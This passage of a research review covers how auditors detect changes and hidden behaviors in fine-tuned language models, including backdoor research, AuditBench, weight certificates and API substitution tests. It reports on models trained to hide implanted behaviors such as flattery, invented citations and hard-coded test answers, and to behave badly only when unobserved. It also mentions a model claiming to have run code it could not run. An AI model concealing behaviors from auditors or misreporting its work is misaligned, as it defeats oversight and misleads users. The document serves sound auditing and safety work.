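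The effects of harmful training can also spread widely. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), bad data from four unrelated subjects acted through a shared set of activation directions that the starting model already had. Removing those directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. A change that spreads this far should be visible in an average over ordinary prompts. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. It also found that models learned the intended task before becoming misaligned.

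Mixed training data gives the clearest evidence on the other side. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on 90%.

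They suggest that training can fit bad examples by making the model worse everywhere or only when the prompt contains a cue from those examples. Training on the harmless conversations penalizes general misbehavior but not misbehavior tied to the cue. When the cue was present, the misalignment extended to many subjects besides code, but an average over prompts without the cue would still miss it.

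Developers usually train on mixed data, so they can't rely on harmful changes spreading to ordinary prompts. A small average divergence is more reassuring after training on one uniform dataset from a trusted source. An attacker can also deliberately confine a behavior to certain prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant conditional dispositions in a classifier that no efficient test can find.

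### Large updates that change little

A large update also doesn't guarantee changed dispositions. Rescaling two layers in opposite directions can move the weights any distance without changing any output. Large random changes can also have little effect. Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. From a sample of random directions, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions would leave its safety score unchanged. If the noise covers all 7.6 billion weights, it moves them a distance of 0.01 × √7,600,000,000, or about 870.

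The effect of a small update depends heavily on its direction. In the worst direction found, even the smallest step tested destroyed the model's abilities. Fine-tuning falls between the most and least harmful directions. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found a similar safe region around the original weights, using two ways of judging safety and two sets of prompts.

An unchanged score does not guarantee unchanged dispositions. Chen and colleagues scored each answer on four benchmarks only as a success or failure. Inside the safe region, the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed correct. The region is also smaller in small models, which may be why Altaf's random noise did so much damage to a small Qwen model even though it was no larger than a real update.

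Some random changes even improve a model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many models with weights close to a trained model's are better at particular tasks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or exceeded those gains on most reasoning tasks by adding random constants to the output scores of an unchanged model. So a model's answers can change noticeably even when its weights stay the same.

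### Certificates for the size of an update

A developer may still have to prove that an update is small or simple, for instance because a contract allows only a LoRA adapter of a certain rank. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, describe certificates that prove this without revealing the weights. The provider of the starting model and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes their weights without disclosing them. The fine-tuner then publishes a proof about the difference between the two sets of weights, which anyone can check. The proof can take three forms:

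- **Rank.** A matrix of rank r is a sum of r simpler matrices, each the product of one column and one row. The fine-tuner commits to these columns and rows, and the check encodes both the sum and the actual update as polynomials. It then compares the two at a random point. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the chance that different polynomials agree there is below 2⁻²⁴³.
- **Sparsity.** The fine-tuner commits to a list of at most k changed weights. The check multiplies every weight's change by a random number, adds up the results, and compares the total with the total for the listed weights alone. An undeclared change would almost certainly make the totals differ.
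- **Norm.** The check multiplies every weight's change by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Small updates give small totals. The fine-tuner proves that the total stays below a limit for each of 40 sets of random signs.

The norm check is weaker than the paper's theorem states. If the policy allows a Frobenius norm of at most ε, then with 40 sets of signs and the paper's chosen error rate of 0.5%, the formula allows totals of up to 4.4ε. An update that changes a single weight by 4ε always gives a total of 4ε or −4ε, so it passes even though its norm is four times the limit. By this formula, most updates with a norm of 1.5ε should also pass, but 498 of 500 failed in the paper's tests, so the prototype presumably used a stricter limit. Averaging the squares of the totals, which estimates the squared norm, would catch the single-weight change.

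Shang and colleagues certified a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, while the full weight difference was 216 megabytes. At the same speed per weight, a proof for a model with 8 billion weights would take nearly seven hours to produce. These times are probably optimistic, because the prototype only simulates some of the cryptography.

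The certificates stay short because the permitted updates have a simple structure. If the policy's only restriction were that at most a tenth of the weights could change, any proof with a statistical guarantee would have to grow in proportion to the size of the model.

Even a perfect certificate describes only the change in weights, not the change in behavior. Updates A and B would get the same certificate, because each changes one weight by 10. A rank limit rules out little, since Goel and colleagues used rank-1 adapters to hide a topic behind a secret code. A norm limit would also limit how much the outputs change if the auditor knew how much the network could amplify a weight change, but the known bounds on this amplification are loose and multiply over layers. A sound certificate can still stop a fine-tuner from passing off a completely different model as a small update.

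## Using the measures to audit fine-tuning and detect tampering

A certificate can prove that an update stayed within an agreed limit, but most auditors receive only a model and its developer's description of it. They have to find out whether it is the model they think it is, how far it has moved from the starting model, what has changed, and whether the change is acceptable. Which methods they can use depends on their access:

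| Question | Weights of both models | Tuned weights only | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same model? | Compare file hashes | Compare the hash with a signed record | Compare answers statistically |
| How far has it moved? | Output divergence, weight distance, activation shift | No direct measure | Rough output divergence, if the starting model's answers are on record |
| What has changed? | Model diffing | Prompting, reading activations, further training as a probe | Comparison of finished answers |
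| Is the change acceptable? | Behavioral tests before and after | Behavioral tests against a fixed standard | Behavioral tests against a fixed standard |

An auditor who has only the tuned weights can sometimes find the starting model, because developers publish many starting models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gives a score for whether one set of weights descends from another. The cosine similarity that Altaf used to recognize a wrong base model is a simpler check.

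### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so if two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, the auditor learns only that something changed, not whether someone rounded one weight or retrained the whole model.

The recorded hash must also be genuine. *Modelstamp* (2026) points out that an attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded hash will pass the check. A digital signature prevents this as long as the signing key is safe. The security foundation OpenSSF has a format for signing one list of hashes that covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, and NVIDIA reports signing each model version this way.

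A signature identifies who vouched for a file but not how they made it. Anyone can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for trained models, because repeating the training would not produce exactly the same bits.

Some later steps, such as quantization, can be repeated. Many people use quantized copies of a model, whose weights a third party has rounded to save memory. The developer's signature doesn't cover these copies, and the third party could sign a backdoored version with an equally valid signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that the third party also sign a record of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone can repeat it and compare the result.

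### Testing a model behind an interface

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, and the model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether OpenAI's own identifiers solve this problem. Over two months, they sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names and recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the system's configuration. Four of the names included a date and supposedly referred to a fixed version, but each of these returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The codes may reflect changes in hardware or software, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether the weights changed.

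The alternative is to test the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are nearly tied, and sets the temperature as low as possible. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises the logit of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%, so a few answers are enough.

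For a small update Δ, the power of the best possible test depends on n × ΔᵀFΔ, where n is the number of answers and F is the Fisher information for the test prompt. ΔᵀFΔ also approximates KL divergence. As the temperature approaches zero, ΔᵀFΔ grows without limit for almost any update if the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if they are not.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open-weight models, using five prompts and three answers to each. A model fine-tuned for just one step scored higher than an unchanged one about 87% of the time. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

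The method's sensitivity is also a drawback, because changes in hardware or software can set off an alarm. One fine-tuning step is unlikely to change a disposition that anyone cares about. An alarm is therefore a good reason to repeat an audit, but it is poor evidence of harm.

Other tests try to ignore legitimate differences between providers. Substitution is a real concern: an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites, found that a third of the Llama endpoints it examined deviated from the reference weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. It requires the advertised model's weights and gives each answer the score

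z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative log-probability of the answer under the advertised model. The test sets the temperature so that the scores of the whole batch center on zero, which corrects for differences that affect every answer. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

With 200 requests, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the other model was a close relative, an earlier Qwen release running on its developer's platform with default settings, the detection rate was 0% when it wrote a tenth of the answers and 7% when it wrote a quarter. *API-TAIL* did not test fine-tuned copies of the advertised model, which could be even harder to detect, especially if the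 temperature adjustment absorbs part of the change.

A dishonest provider may also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore compares the answers prompt by prompt and combines the results so that it can detect a substitution even when only a few prompts reveal it. This doesn't help if the provider recognizes every test prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger option, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the exact model and settings. This requires the provider's cooperation, which few commercial services are likely to offer soon because the engineering costs are high.

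### AuditBench: which tools help an auditing agent

Identity tests don't reveal what changed. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, is the most systematic comparison of tools for finding that out. It covers 14 hidden behaviors, including flattering the user, encouraging emotional attachment, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers to programming tests as real solutions.

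The team implanted each behavior using either 40,000 documents that described it or 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary transcripts. They then trained the models not to confess, using either SFT, which taught them evasive answers, or a method called KTO, which also penalized confessions. Applying the four training combinations to each of 14 behaviors produced 56 models.

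The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

Three of the tools changed how the model produced text. Prefilling forced its answer to begin with chosen words, user persona sampling made it write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results to the agent.

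| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The unscaffolded tools failed largely because the agent didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

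Some tools distracted the agent. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. For example, when the agent audited a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and never checked for hard-coding.

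Five tools, including honesty steering, used the model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that were also trained with SFT not to confess, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. On one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model without access to its activations.

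How the models acquired their behavior mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. No tool raised the success rate on the KTO group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of these tools compared the tuned model with its starting model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a method that does, SVD rank truncation, and found that it also worked poorly on transcript-trained models. Access to the starting weights therefore does not remove the main difficulty.

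The agent also achieved these success rates under favorable conditions. It was allowed ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behavior. AuditBench therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit because they are narrow fine-tunes.

### Further training as a probe

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden behavior by trying to teach it to the model. A model that already has the behavior in some rare context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that lacks it.

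The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model for about 100 steps on obvious examples of the behavior, but lets training change only a random fraction p of the parameters. The score is

R = behavior after training a fraction p / behavior after training all parameters

A high R at a small p suggests that the model already had the behavior. The fraction p matters because almost any model can learn the behavior if all of its parameters can change, and no model can if too few of them can change.

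Kane and colleagues trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. But limited-parameter fine-tuning that changed 5% of the parameters made each model show its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did, even though the training examples did not include the trigger.

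The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were built on. These models came from the hardest group, trained with transcripts and KTO, though Kane and colleagues chose ones that showed their behavior clearly. The examples only had to be on a related subject. For a model skeptical of AI laws, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

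It also worked on a behavior that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search for prompts had not found in the model.

An auditor has to suspect a particular behavior before using this probe, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues also did not establish error rates. Some behaviors are hard for any model to learn, so R is hard to interpret without a control. For example, the model trained to be lazy barely relearned that behavior when training was limited.

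The probe would fail on update A in the two-weight example. Training on harmful answers to common prompts changes only w₁, which is 0 both before and after update A. The method can therefore reveal a hidden behavior only if the behavior depends partly on weights that also affect answers to common prompts.

### What an alarm means

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. The chance that an alarm is right is

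P(dangerous | alarm) = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of runs that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous runs missed, and f is the false alarm rate on safe runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are dangerous. With the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured for their seven-trait monitor and for the size of the adapter's whole update, the results would be:

| | Seven-trait monitor | Size of the whole update |
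|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs flagged, out of 100 | 98 | 50 |
| Safe runs flagged, out of 9,900 | 198 | 1,653 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 3% |
| Dangerous share of runs not flagged | 0.02% | 0.6% |

An alarm from the monitor raises the chance that a run is dangerous only from 1% to 3%, but it is useful for choosing which runs to test further. If a behavioral test then missed 10% of dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, a run flagged by both would have about a 58% chance of being dangerous.

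If only 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, about 5% of the monitor's alarms are correct. The true share of dangerous runs is hard to know and depends on how danger is defined. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that their safety scores averaged 4.9 points lower than that model's. But two of the eight, including the base model from before instruction training, accounted for most of the drop, and without them the average drop was about 1.3 points. A group of Qwen models showed no average drop. The sample also included models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so it can't provide a base rate for ordinary fine-tuning.

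The calculation also applies error rates measured on checkpoints to whole runs. The monitor gave no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22%. At that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every dangerous run. The 33% is therefore an illustration, and a reliable figure would require tests on many more safe runs.

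These figures don't apply to deliberate tampering. An attacker who knows how a detector works can choose a change it will miss, so the detector's average error rate on ordinary runs is a poor estimate of its chance of catching the attacker.

### When the law treats a modification as significant

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as keeping technical documentation and summarizing the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the news site PYMNTS, the basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

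The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes fixed thresholds that a modifier can use if the original compute is unknown. They are one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for others.

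The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission dates them 18 July 2025, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026. Since the day and month match, the difference looks like a misprint rather than a revision, but it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on the one-third criterion.

Compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changed a model's dispositions. If a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier using the same compute per token would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues made models misaligned with 1,000 examples, each used twice. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, that is 2 million tokens, or 2.5 million times fewer. The amount of compute also doesn't show whether the training was harmful. For example, Nghiem and colleagues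 used the same settings and number of examples for reckless sports stories as for safety-conscious ones.

A large change in dispositions that increased systemic risk could still meet the Commission's basic test, but the compute criterion would not detect it. The criterion also applies only to modifications by someone other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life. That provider keeps its existing duties, which for models with systemic risk include evaluation and risk assessment.

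California's SB 53 may cover more changes, because Ristea and Mavroudis describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". An auditor would still need to know which version the developer had evaluated.

### What developers do

Developers can use every measure in this field because they have the weights from before and after fine-tuning, the training data and the checkpoints in between. But their audits seem to rely mainly on behavior. Kane and colleagues, citing 2026 safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, write that audits before release typically consist of prompting a model and observing its answers. This description doesn't rule out that developers also use model diffing internally.

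Monitoring of models after release has had gaps. Chauvin and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse, went undetected for weeks, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI has deprecated its configuration codes, and its newer interface does not return them, so outside auditors have less information for deciding whether an earlier result still applies.

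### A sequence of checks

An auditor with full access could work through the following steps. An auditor with less access will have to skip some of them and drop the claims that depend on them.

1. Record hashes of the weights, configuration and tokenizer, along with the system prompt and sampling settings. For a hosted model, store answers to a set of sensitive prompts. A later match between hashes supports the claim that the files are the same. A match between answers supports only the claim that the test detected no change.
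2. Confirm the starting model with a signature or a comparison of weights. This supports the claim that any differences come from the training under audit and not from using the wrong base model.
3. Measure output divergence on a named set of prompts, and record the activation shift on the same prompts. The auditor can then state how far the model moved on average on those prompts, and use the result to decide how much testing to do. A small result is not a reason to skip the remaining steps.
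4. Search for the content of the change with at least one method based on weights and one based on outputs, since some backdoors evade one kind but not the other. This produces hypotheses about what changed. If it produces none, the auditor can report only that these methods found nothing.
5. Measure a disposition profile in the starting model, the tuned model and a control run, and include every hypothesis from the previous step. With enough answers and a margin chosen in advance, this supports a claim that a behavior changed by less than the margin on the tested class of prompts.
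6. For behaviors that would be especially harmful, search for prompts that trigger them and try limited-parameter fine-tuning with suitable controls. A prompt that repeatedly triggers the behavior proves that the model can show it. A negative result lowers suspicion of that behavior but does not rule out a backdoor.
7. Compare the measured rates with limits set before the audit, and repeat the identity check after release. If the model passes both, the auditor can say that it met those limits on the tested prompts and that the identity check found no sign of a different model in use.
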